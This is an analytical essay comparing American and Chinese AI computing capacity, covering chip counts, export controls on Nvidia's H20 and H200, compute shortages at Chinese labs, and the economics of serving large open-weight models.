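Heim then compares an AI system to a remote colleague one has never met in person. The number of these "AI employees" an economy can deploy depends on its compute, and he estimated that the United States had roughly ten times as much as China. The United States could therefore deploy about ten times as many AI employees in drug discovery, logistics, robotics and AI research. Their work would raise productivity and speed up innovation, so the advantage would compound over time.

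The essay supports every step of the general argument except the claim that rivals cannot soon reach parity in chips. It is weak on that claim because much of it lists ways China had already got around American controls.

In the largest case, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, used a proxy company to obtain about 3 million dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Dies are the pieces of silicon from which a finished chip is assembled. Heim estimated that the resulting chips, though about four years behind the American state of the art, would together match about 1 million H100s. He contrasted this with smuggling, for which the highest estimates he knew of were tens of thousands of chips.

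His ten-to-one ratio does not quite match his own chart, which gives the United States 77% of compute and China 12%, or a little over six to one. The chart appears in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a reprint of the essay.

### Counting the chips

Several groups have since counted more carefully. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026) added up the AI chips Chinese companies get through every route and arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing power.

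| Route | H100e, central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Huawei's two main chips account for about 700,000 of the domestic total. That is fewer than the million Heim expected from the TSMC dies alone, so Huawei may not have turned all of those dies into working chips.

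He also seems to have underrated smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates it at 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations allege almost 300,000. Epoch adjusted that number for false allegations and undetected cases, then combined it with a separate estimate based on the number of black-market dealers in China and how much each one sells. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch's would raise the Chinese total to about 3 million.

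American compute is easier to count than Chinese compute, although estimates differ on what to include. The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of it, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5%, and their share had been falling. The American lead is therefore about fourteen to one. Adding smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's count leaves out, to the Chinese total reduces the lead to about nine to one, and also adding the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad reduces it to about five to one.

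Heim's ratio of ten to one therefore fits the chips that China owns. But a rented chip does the same work as an owned one while the rental lasts, so five to one is the better figure for counting AI employees. Even that may be slightly too high, because some of the rented chips belong to Oracle and are counted on both sides of the ratio.

Measuring in H100e also understates China's ability to run models, because the unit counts arithmetic operations, while how fast a chip runs a large model depends heavily on how fast it reads its memory. Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with American export rules, has little arithmetic power but very fast memory. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e, though ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at serving users. If each H20 counted as a full H100, China's total would rise to about 4.1 million,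 and the American lead in running models would be closer to 3.5 to one. Some American chips might need a similar correction.

A day later, ChinaTalk published a second estimate, by Nick Corvino, that started from the work Chinese AI systems do. He estimated that serving all of China's users takes about 237,000 H100e running continuously. Because chips in service are busy only about 55% of the time, this requires 431,000, and training needs another 128,000. He then assumed that only 20% of the chips China has acquired are in use at any moment, since the rest are in transit, awaiting installation or held in reserve. Dividing the total of 559,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million H100e acquired.

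The two totals agree almost exactly, but this is weak evidence because the second depends heavily on the assumed share of chips in use. It would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. Corvino based his 20% on conversations and commonly proposed figures. If he is right, China could get much more work from its existing chips by keeping more of them running, though the same may be true of the United States.

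### Services short of chips

If Heim's factory comparison is right, Chinese developers should have good models but too few chips to serve everyone who wants to use them. This happened to Moonshot in July 2026. Days after releasing Kimi K3, which beat leading American models on some benchmarks, the company stopped accepting new subscribers. It said that "demand has pushed close to the limits of our current capacity" and promised to reopen subscriptions in batches as it added chips (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Existing subscribers kept their access, but many users found K3 noticeably slower than the top American models.

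From 15 November 2026, users of DeepSeek's free app and website faced daily quotas, which some reached after less than two hours of use. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) reports that the notices users received blamed busy servers. DeepSeek also cut the longest input to about 40,000 characters and stopped supporting long conversations after a period of inactivity. The company announced no policy and gave no public explanation. An unnamed industry insider told Yicai that DeepSeek may have to choose between training new models, serving paying software developers and offering free chat. The limits considerably restrict people who revise papers or work through long documents, though light users may hardly notice them.

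A lack of chips may not fully explain DeepSeek's limits. Its app has no paid plan, so the company cannot ration by price. A developer found quota-management code in its website that also mentioned a "coding plan", so the limits may partly be preparation for charging users. Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) describes the limits as part of a wider change in which, as new models arrive more slowly, several Chinese developers are looking for growth in applications and in the software that surrounds a model.

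Prices give mixed evidence of a compute shortage. Chen (2026), in *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization*, wrote in August that leading Chinese developers were reportedly raising prices after a long price war. A report from a Chinese government research academy, described in Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026), found that the average price rose from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026, after converting different billing methods to a common basis. Daily use reached about 500 trillion tokens in June, nearly four times December's level. These increases are consistent with demand outrunning supply, but Global Times, a state newspaper, attributes them to better models that customers are willing to pay for.

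*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026), an adaptation of a Chinese article on how DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu set their prices, reports cuts of up to 99% over six months. A developer that was out of chips would have little reason to cut prices so far. Some of the same companies have started charging more at peak hours, which suggests capacity runs short at certain times of day. Efficient models probably explain much of the low prices, and Chinese developers had reason to build them because chips were scarce.

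Alibaba and Zhipu have said less about rationing and more about where their chips will come from. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that executives of Alibaba and Tencent told investors to expect greater reliance on Chinese chips. Alibaba's chief executive has said that the company is already training its next Qwen models on its own chips. Zhipu earns over 60% of its revenue from models that business customers run on their own premises, so those customers bear much of the burden of finding chips.

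### The gap in models, and why it may widen

Heim's forecast that Chinese models would draw level in 2025 was premature. In April, Kyle Chan (2026) said in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to a House of Representatives committee, that China's best models still trailed by "several months or more". Alvin Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, written at about the same time, put the gap at two to three months. Epoch AI's average since 2023 is seven months, and Raschka's measure of Kimi K3.1 Pro in December was about three. Moonshot's own tests show that model level with the leaders. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, it scored 65.7%, against 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A developer's own scores are the least reliable of these measures, but the models are close enough on all of them for the argument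 to apply.

Late in 2026 that began to look less secure. An American rule that took effect on 19 November requires some overseas data centres to get a licence before renting large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. The rule targets the largest source in ChinaTalk's table. Moonshot rents the chips it trains on and prefers overseas providers. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, the company expects that losing all access abroad would lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might slip to the middle of 2027, and one source said capacity inside China could not make up the difference.

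Moonshot evidently uses rented chips abroad for large training runs, which contradicts ChinaTalk's assumption that Chinese companies probably can't do so because of the delay in sending data so far.

Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but missed that date partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. The new rule could delay the model into 2027. The Business Times reports that Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime and claims that it performs like models three or four times its size. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. He expects the rule's effect to vary among developers, since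 Moonshot and Alibaba depend more heavily on Nvidia chips abroad than other Chinese developers.

These delays affect flagship models, which a chip shortage should harm least according to the factory comparison. Heim allowed for this possibility. Training runs had grown from two chips in 2012 to hundreds of thousands in 2025, and he estimated that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's best chips to replace 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. As the runs grow, a country short of chips may be unable to gather enough to train even one flagship model. The United States would then lead in models as well as chips. That would be a stronger position than Heim described, but a poor test of his claim, because nobody could tell how much of the advantage came from running more copies.

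### "Strategic compute"

By 2026 Congress was hearing the argument that a lead in models is worth little without the chips to run them. On 26 May Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the Republican and Democratic leaders of both chambers about what he called strategic compute, a dedicated, ready supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff that the government could use to run the most advanced models. He wrote that America's lead "will matter only if the United States can deploy AI" for its security and values. This is close to Heim's condition, though the letter does not cite him.

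In the letter, Lehane argues that an agency that waits until it needs a model will not have the chips to run it, because models improve within months while data centres take much longer to build. His example is Los Alamos National Laboratory, which could run OpenAI's o3 for national security research because it already had a suitable supercomputer. He also notes that models are rapidly getting better at finding software flaws, and the government's defenders would need chips to use this ability before attackers do. He cites as a precedent the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the crude oil that the United States stores in case supply is disrupted.

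The comparison with oil is imperfect because oil can be stored for years, whereas unused computing time is lost and chips soon fall behind newer ones. A reserve of chips would have to sit partly idle or do ordinary work that an emergency would interrupt. Lehane concedes that there are differences and asks for compute that is "refreshable".

Heim was also writing about the whole economy, whereas OpenAI's Lehane asks for chips under government control. OpenAI would benefit, since a government with more chips would need models to run on them. Lehane's letter names no country, referring only to "adversaries", but it does illustrate a gap in comparisons of national totals, which is that no single actor can direct all of a country's chips. The letter cites a New York Times report that the White House had approved $9 billion to help the spy agencies catch up on AI, at a time when American companies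 owned most of the world's AI chips.

### The case for adoption

Heim's critics doubt that running more copies is the best measure of success. Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, accepts that the United States would hold a decisive advantage if only compute and the race to human-level AI mattered. But in Chan's account, China's government mostly wants AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and Chinese companies compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in machines. *China is running multiple AI races*, an earlier Brookings commentary, makes the same argument.

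More efficient models need fewer chips for the same work. Chinese developers rely on mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of a model for each token, and on quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. DeepSeek's sparse attention avoids comparing every token with every other one. These methods raise the number of tokens per chip in the formula for tasks per day. American companies can use them too, and Chan says they are working on quantization, but he thinks efficiency is more central to research in China, where necessity drives it.

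Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China and is now a fellow at the Asia Society, argues that models are becoming a commodity. He says the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year of 2026 were within a few percent of the American frontier at about a tenth of the price. When models are cheap and abundant, he argues, the advantage passes to whoever uses them most effectively. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) similarly describes the rivalry as two bets, an American one on frontier ability and a Chinese one on deployment at scale.

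Chinese models are also popular abroad. Chan notes that they have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, and that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. In the week ending 15 November, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash handled more tokens (59.2 trillion) than any other model on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Foreign companies can run these models on their own chips, so China's influence abroad need not depend on how many chips it has.

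Electricity is China's other strength. Chan reports that China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about four-fifths of it solar and wind, while American developers warn of a growing shortage of power for data centres. Plentiful power lets China use less efficient chips, as Huawei does when it builds large clusters to make up for the weakness of each chip. Power does not limit China's fleet today. An H100 draws about 700 watts, and a data centre needs roughly twice the power of its chips, so 2.8 million H100e would take about 4 gigawatts, or perhaps two or three times that with less efficient chips. More power will help China most once its factories can supply the chips.

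The critics' strongest argument is that chips are often not what holds AI back. The founder of a Chinese education company told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that the American restrictions had barely affected companies that build AI into their products, because few of them train their own models. Graylin gives the example of the American military, where certifying a model for sensitive use can take more than a year. Press reports suggest that it planned recent operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old. More chips would not have sped up certification. Heim's argument allows for this kind of failure, since he claimed an advantage for the United States only "if leveraged strategically".

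Adoption still requires chips, and how many depends on the kind of use. Corvino estimated that about 300 million casual Chinese users, at roughly 1,000 tokens a day each, need only about 1,000 H100e. At the rate he uses elsewhere for business customers, they would need closer to 16,000, which is still under 7% of the computing he attributes to serving users. A country can therefore give everyone a chatbot with very few chips. Agents that work for hours on software or documents need much more computing, and DeepSeek's quotas affect their users most. The case for adoption is strong for the uses common in 2026 but weaker for the AI employees Heim had in mind.

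### Ten times the chips, ten times the work?

Testing Heim's claim would take at least four kinds of data for each country: how many chips are used to run models rather than train them, how many hours a day those chips run, how many tokens they produce, and how much finished work those tokens yield. Even good data on the first three would not be enough, because if American agents used ten times as many tokens as Chinese agents to write software that nobody needed, the token count would still seem to confirm the claim.

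Hardly any of this is available in comparable form. Chips are the best documented item, but Epoch AI cautions that its figures track owners rather than users. It cannot tell whether the largest American companies devote more of their chips to renting to customers, developing models or improving their own products. Google and Meta, for example, run large AI systems that choose advertisements and posts, and few people would call these systems employees. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, measure a nation's power in AI partly by its total computing power, but they present this as an assumption in a model they have not yet tested.

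Token counts are even harder to interpret. Corvino converted the tokens used by OpenAI's business customers into chips at 0.8 million tokens per H100e per hour. At that rate, the 500 trillion tokens a day reported for China in June would need about 26 million H100e, more than the whole world had six months earlier. The two figures must therefore cover different kinds of tokens. The official Chinese count probably includes many tokens processed by small models and many that models only read, which takes far less computing than writing.

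The nearest thing to a comparison of how much work AI does in each country is Corvino's estimate in ChinaTalk that Chinese companies use AI through paid connections at roughly 40% of the American level. If that were right, the United States would get about two and a half times as much of this work from at least five times as many chips. But Corvino based the 40% on a general impression that Chinese companies have built AI less deeply into their operations, and he says that neither Chinese nor Western developers disclose much about business use.

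Better evidence may come from the rule on rented chips. Some data centres that already serve Chinese customers must obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA. If many are refused, Chinese developers could lose a large part of their compute within a few months while keeping the same models. Changes in their prices, quotas and token counts would then show how much they had depended on those chips. New Huawei chips and more efficient models would make the effect harder to measure, and a sudden loss of capacity may not have the same size of effect as an equal gain in a country that already has plenty.

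## Export rules for chips that run models: the H20 and the H200

Part of the American lead in chips comes from rules that keep Nvidia's best products out of China. The rules have mainly limited how much arithmetic an exported chip can do, and Nvidia's H20 stayed within that limit. The US government spent much of 2025 and 2026 deciding whether to let China buy the H20 and, later, the more powerful H200.

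### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A model handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it reads the prompt, which may include documents, code or an earlier conversation. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can process thousands of tokens at once, and the speed of this phase depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic. The model stores the results in a key-value (KV) cache, a record of the text so far.

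In the second phase, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Stratechery's newsletter essay *The Inference Shift* (2026) explains that the chip has to read both the weights and the KV cache from memory for every token. The arithmetic for one token is small compared with the data it needs, so the processors spend much of their time waiting for data. The speed of decode therefore depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory.

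The makers publish these figures for four chips, with arithmetic at 16-bit precision:

| Chip | Arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 800 | 128 | 3.2 |

The H20 does about 15% as much arithmetic per second as the H100, but it has more memory and reads it faster. A model with 30 billion weights needs about 60 billion operations to process one prompt token. At full speed, an H100 processes a 10,000-token prompt for this model in 0.6 seconds and an H20 in about 4 seconds.

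In the writing phase the order reverses, and the H20 is faster than the H100. After storing the model's weights, the H100 has room for the caches of 20 users and the H20 for 36. To write one more token for every user, a chip has to read its whole memory once, which takes about 24 milliseconds on both the H100 and the H20. The H100 can therefore write at most about 840 tokens a second, and the H20 about 1,500. The H200 has room for 81 users and can write at most about 2,750. No real system reaches these limits. With a much smaller model, the H20's lead over the H100 would shrink to about a fifth, which is its lead in bandwidth.

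The H20 is weak at reading prompts (prefill), which matters for agents because they reread long records of their own work. Operators can reduce the problem by saving the KV cache instead of recomputing it, or by running prefill and decode on different chips. Huawei is designing chips for this split. For 2026 it announced two versions of the Ascend 950, the successor to its leading 2025 chip, the 910C. One is for prefill and has cheaper, slower memory, and the other is for decode and training and has faster memory.

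### How memory entered the rules

The first American limits, in 2022, were easy to design around. Heim said in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that Nvidia's first chips for China were just as effective as the ones they replaced, and that the United States lost a year as a result. The government tightened the rules in October 2023. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H100 scores about 15,800. The H20, which Nvidia designed after the change, scores 2,368, just below one of the new thresholds, 2,400.

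In December 2024 the United States also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the costly type that AI chips use. Heim thought this would probably affect deployment more than training, because running models needs more memory, though he doubted that officials had written down this reason.

In April 2025 the US government notified Nvidia, without publishing a rule, that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia disclosed that the requirement covered any chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its links to other chips. The company wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and commitments. In July it said that the government had promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from Chinese H20 sales. By then Chinese regulators were questioning the chip's security and discouraging companies from buying it. Nvidia reported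 only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025.

President Donald Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) provided the legal basis on 15 January 2026 with a rule that replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The rule applied to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 TB per second, which covered the H200 and AMD's similar MI325X but excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use or reduce production for those customers. Buyers had to screen for compliance, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the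 chips. The government charged a 25% tariff on the chips when they entered the country for testing.

Nvidia asked two Chinese customers, Alibaba and ByteDance, to comment on a draft of these conditions that it had received from the Commerce Department, and its lawyer Tim Teter presented their position to American agencies. This account comes from a House committee's summary of Teter's testimony, reported in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). Nobody has established whether the companies' comments changed the final conditions. The department replied that agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with licence applicants.

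The rule of 19 November 2026 on rented chips also sets its limit in TPP. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). TechCrunch estimates that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers data centres used to train models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppliers now also need licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though qualifying American companies are exempt.

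This threshold counts only arithmetic performance, so an H200 uses up no more of the allowance than an H100, although its memory is 43% faster. The threshold may also restrict training more than inference, because chips used for training must share their results before each new step and so have to work as one linked system. Copies of a model that serve different users don't have to be connected, so a company could in principle rent fewer than 750 chips at each of many separate sites. BIS might still treat the sites as one, since the rule adds up data centres that share workloads.

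### Approved chips and delivered chips

On 19 November, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licence records for December 2025 to May 2026. Chipmakers had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). According to Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026), Nvidia had approval for 75,000 chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and AMD had similar approvals for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. The records marked all these orders "not shipped".

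Chris McGuire, a former American official, objected that more than 30% of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon links to China's military. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that he also doubted the Commerce Department had done any serious national security review. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who oversees export controls, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

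Few H200s had reached China by the summer. In May about ten companies had clearance to buy the chip, but Nvidia had delivered none. On 14 July Kessler told the committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). His statement included Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

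By then China's government was the main obstacle. In July it told companies that they could buy a limited number of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, and that it preferred Chinese processors for inference. ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's US license was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that these chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which could not supply enough power to run them.

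In early November, two unnamed people estimated that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Running them all would take about 0.8 gigawatts, including power for the rest of the data centre. Several large internet companies had each brought about 10,000 H200s into the mainland, and smaller numbers had arrived through intermediaries. Demand was strong, since a server with eight H200s sold on the unofficial market for over 6 million yuan (about $900,000), three times its price a year earlier.

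Nvidia's accounts are hard to reconcile with that stockpile. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China, covering the H200 and related chips, for the quarter ending 25 October. If those sales included all 600,000 H200s, the average price would have been at most $4,000. Chinese companies had recently ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards at a list price of about $11,700 each. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 205,000 chips. Either Nvidia or its distributors still owned much of the stock in Hong Kong, or the unnamed sources overstated the stockpile.

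On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales as chief executive, had resigned the week before, after reports of an affair with the head of Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer that American authorities were investigating over suspected smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University told TechCrunch that China had largely refused deliveries of the licensed chips even before Nvidia stopped shipping them, as The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports.

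### What 600,000 H200s would change

Suppose that all 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong entered service in China. The effect on the ratio of American to Chinese compute follows from Epoch AI's count of the world's chips at the end of 2025 and ChinaTalk's 2026 estimate of China's:

1. Five American companies owned 14.2 million H100e and China had the use of 2.8 million, so the American lead was 5.1 to one.
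2. An H200 does the same arithmetic as an H100, so 600,000 of them add 0.6 million H100e and bring China's total to 3.4 million.
3. The lead falls to 14.2 ÷ 3.4, or 4.2 to one.

The same steps give the effect of other quantities, treating every chip as an H200:

| H200s added to China's fleet | China's total (million H100e) | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 5.1 to one |
| 600,000 (the reported Hong Kong stock) | 3.4 | 4.2 to one |
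| 879,000 (approved by May 2026) | 3.7 | 3.9 to one |
| 3.4 million (all that chipmakers requested) | 6.2 | 2.3 to one |

The first sale is large for China, equal to two-thirds of the 904,000 H100e that ChinaTalk credits to all Chinese chipmakers. Its effect on the US lead is modest. The stock figures are a year old, but if both countries had doubled their fleets since then, the 600,000 chips would reduce the lead only from 5.1 to 4.6.

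In memory bandwidth, which matters more for the writing phase, 600,000 H200s equal about 860,000 H100s. If China's H20s also count as full H100s, the sale lowers the American lead from 3.5 to 2.9. The actual lead in running models is probably larger, because many American chips also have faster memory than the H100.

In 2026 Washington was approving the sale of chips to China while preparing to cut off a larger number that Chinese companies already rented. The rule on rented chips could have a bigger effect than the sale. Losing the million or so H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad would raise the American lead to about eight to one, and adding the 600,000 H200s would lower it only to six to one.

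### The case for selling and the case against

Huang told an interviewer in April that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He mainly argued that if American companies can't sell to China, their Chinese competitors will take the market, earn the revenue and improve faster. Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips also write software for them, which makes switching harder. Kessler made a similar case in January, saying that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

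The $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China came to only about 2% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the same quarter, and a 25% tariff on all of it would have brought the government at most $600 million. Nvidia also has more demand than it can meet. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data centre revenue next year, but Kress said the rule would not affect total revenue because of the backlog of orders for newer chips. If she is right, revenue is a weak reason to sell to China at present, though it could become a stronger one if demand elsewhere slows.

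The argument that sales would slow Chinese chipmakers is harder to dismiss. Selling 600,000 H200s would leave China with no more compute in the long run if it reduced Chinese chipmakers' output by about 600,000 H100e. That is two-thirds of everything they had made so far, but as their output grows, even a small slowdown over several years could add up to as much. Nobody has measured whether sales have this effect. Huawei kept expanding while Chinese companies were buying H20s, but no one can observe how fast it would have grown without that competition.

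China's own policy is a reason to doubt the effect. The government reserves inference for Chinese processors, which protects what may become its chipmakers' largest market. It lets in Nvidia's chips mainly for training, where they are hardest to replace. James judged in August that the H200 had come too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips had already cornered the market. Beijing evidently sees dependence on Nvidia as a danger, which supports Huang's reasoning but also means that Beijing won't let the dependence grow.

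Opponents in both American parties worry that the chips will help China's armed forces and shrink the American lead in AI, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Reuters has also reported that a Chinese university with close ties to the army bought H200s in October despite being on an American blacklist.

The objection most relevant to a compute advantage is that the same chip can both train models and run agents. A licence that allows H200s only for training would still add to China's inference capacity, because every H200 that takes over training from a Chinese chip frees that chip to run agents or serve users. This division of work, which Beijing prefers, would therefore increase the number of model copies China can run.

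Stratechery argues that China already has everything it needs to run agents that work overnight, because they don't need quick replies and can use slower processors and cheaper memory. This would make export rules matter less for agents than for training. Stratechery is right about speed but says little about quantity. If a slow chip writes half as many tokens a day, its owner needs twice as many chips for the same output, and China already has too few. The limits that DeepSeek and Moonshot placed on their users in 2026 suggest that cheap hardware had not yet made up for the shortage.

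Some banned chips also reach China despite the controls. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes research that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open-weight models, suggesting that their developers had trained them on Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from China. The tripled price of H200 servers shows that smuggling and other indirect routes fall far short of meeting demand, even though supporters of sales can argue that China gets the chips anyway. At triple the price, the same money buys a third as many chips.

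Both governments also make these decisions for reasons that have little to do with compute. Under a trade truce due to expire on 10 January 2027, the United States agreed to hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting critical minerals, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. Beijing has threatened countermeasures against the November rule. A bargain over rare earths can therefore shrink a compute advantage that depends on export rules, whatever happens to models or chips.

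So few H200s entered service in China in 2026 that the year provides almost no evidence about the effects of selling them. The H20 is a better case to judge by because Chinese companies received it in large numbers. Measured by memory bandwidth, their H20s equal about 1.8 million H100s. The export rule limited arithmetic performance, and by that measure the same chips have only about an eighth as much capacity for writing tokens. This is good evidence for limiting memory bandwidth as well, if the aim is to preserve an advantage in running models. It is weaker evidence for banning all sales, because the effect on Chinese chipmakers is still unmeasured.

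## Open-weight models: free to copy, costly to run

Export rules can keep chips out of a country, but they can't stop people copying a model once its weights are public. Anyone can download GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, and the best such models trail the closed frontier by about four months. A hospital, a start-up and a hyperscaler can therefore all begin with nearly the same model. They then differ in what it costs them to run it and how many chips they can run it on.

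### Serving a model with 3 trillion weights

If Zhipu publishes the roughly 3 trillion weights of GLM-5.5, its delayed flagship model, a host (a company that runs other developers' models for paying customers) could work out its costs as follows.

1. At one byte per weight, a common way to store them, the model takes up 3,000 GB. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so 22 chips would hold the weights and little else. H200s usually come in servers of eight, so the smallest practical set is three servers, or 24 chips, which leaves 384 GB for the KV caches that record each user's text.
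2. An H200 needs 29 milliseconds for the full read of its memory that each new token requires, so each user gets at most 34 tokens a second.
3. If each user's cache takes 1 GB, the three servers can handle 384 users at once and write about 13,000 tokens a second.
4. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, 24 chips cost $48 an hour. In that hour they write 47 million tokens, at about $1.02 per million.

The same steps for larger sets of servers give the following upper limits on speed and lower limits on cost:

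| Servers of eight H200s | Memory left for caches (GB) | Tokens per second | Chip cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 384 | 13,000 | $1.02 |
| 4 | 1,512 | 51,000 | $0.35 |
| 8 | 6,024 | 205,000 | $0.17 |

A fourth server raises the total cost by a third but almost quadruples the output, because the weights take up the same 3,000 GB however many users share them. Each further server brings a smaller gain, and on these assumptions the cost never falls below about 12 cents, however large the fleet. A host with a few dozen servers is therefore nearly as efficient as a hyperscaler, while an organisation with three is much less efficient. Storing each weight in half a byte would cut the three-server cost to about 21 cents, at some risk to quality.

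Three servers, with 24 chips in total, would cost about $900,000 at the Chinese price of late 2025, or $2.7 million at the tripled price a year later. A university could afford them at the lower price, but it would pay for all the chips even if only a few people used them.

Agents cost much more to serve. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, a test of how well hardware serves agents, replays real coding sessions that grow beyond 100,000 tokens. If each session needs a 10 GB cache instead of 1 GB, four servers can hold only 151 sessions at once, and the cost per million tokens rises tenfold to about $3.50. Idle time raises costs further, and at the 55% utilization that Corvino assumed for Chinese chips in service, every cost in the table nearly doubles.

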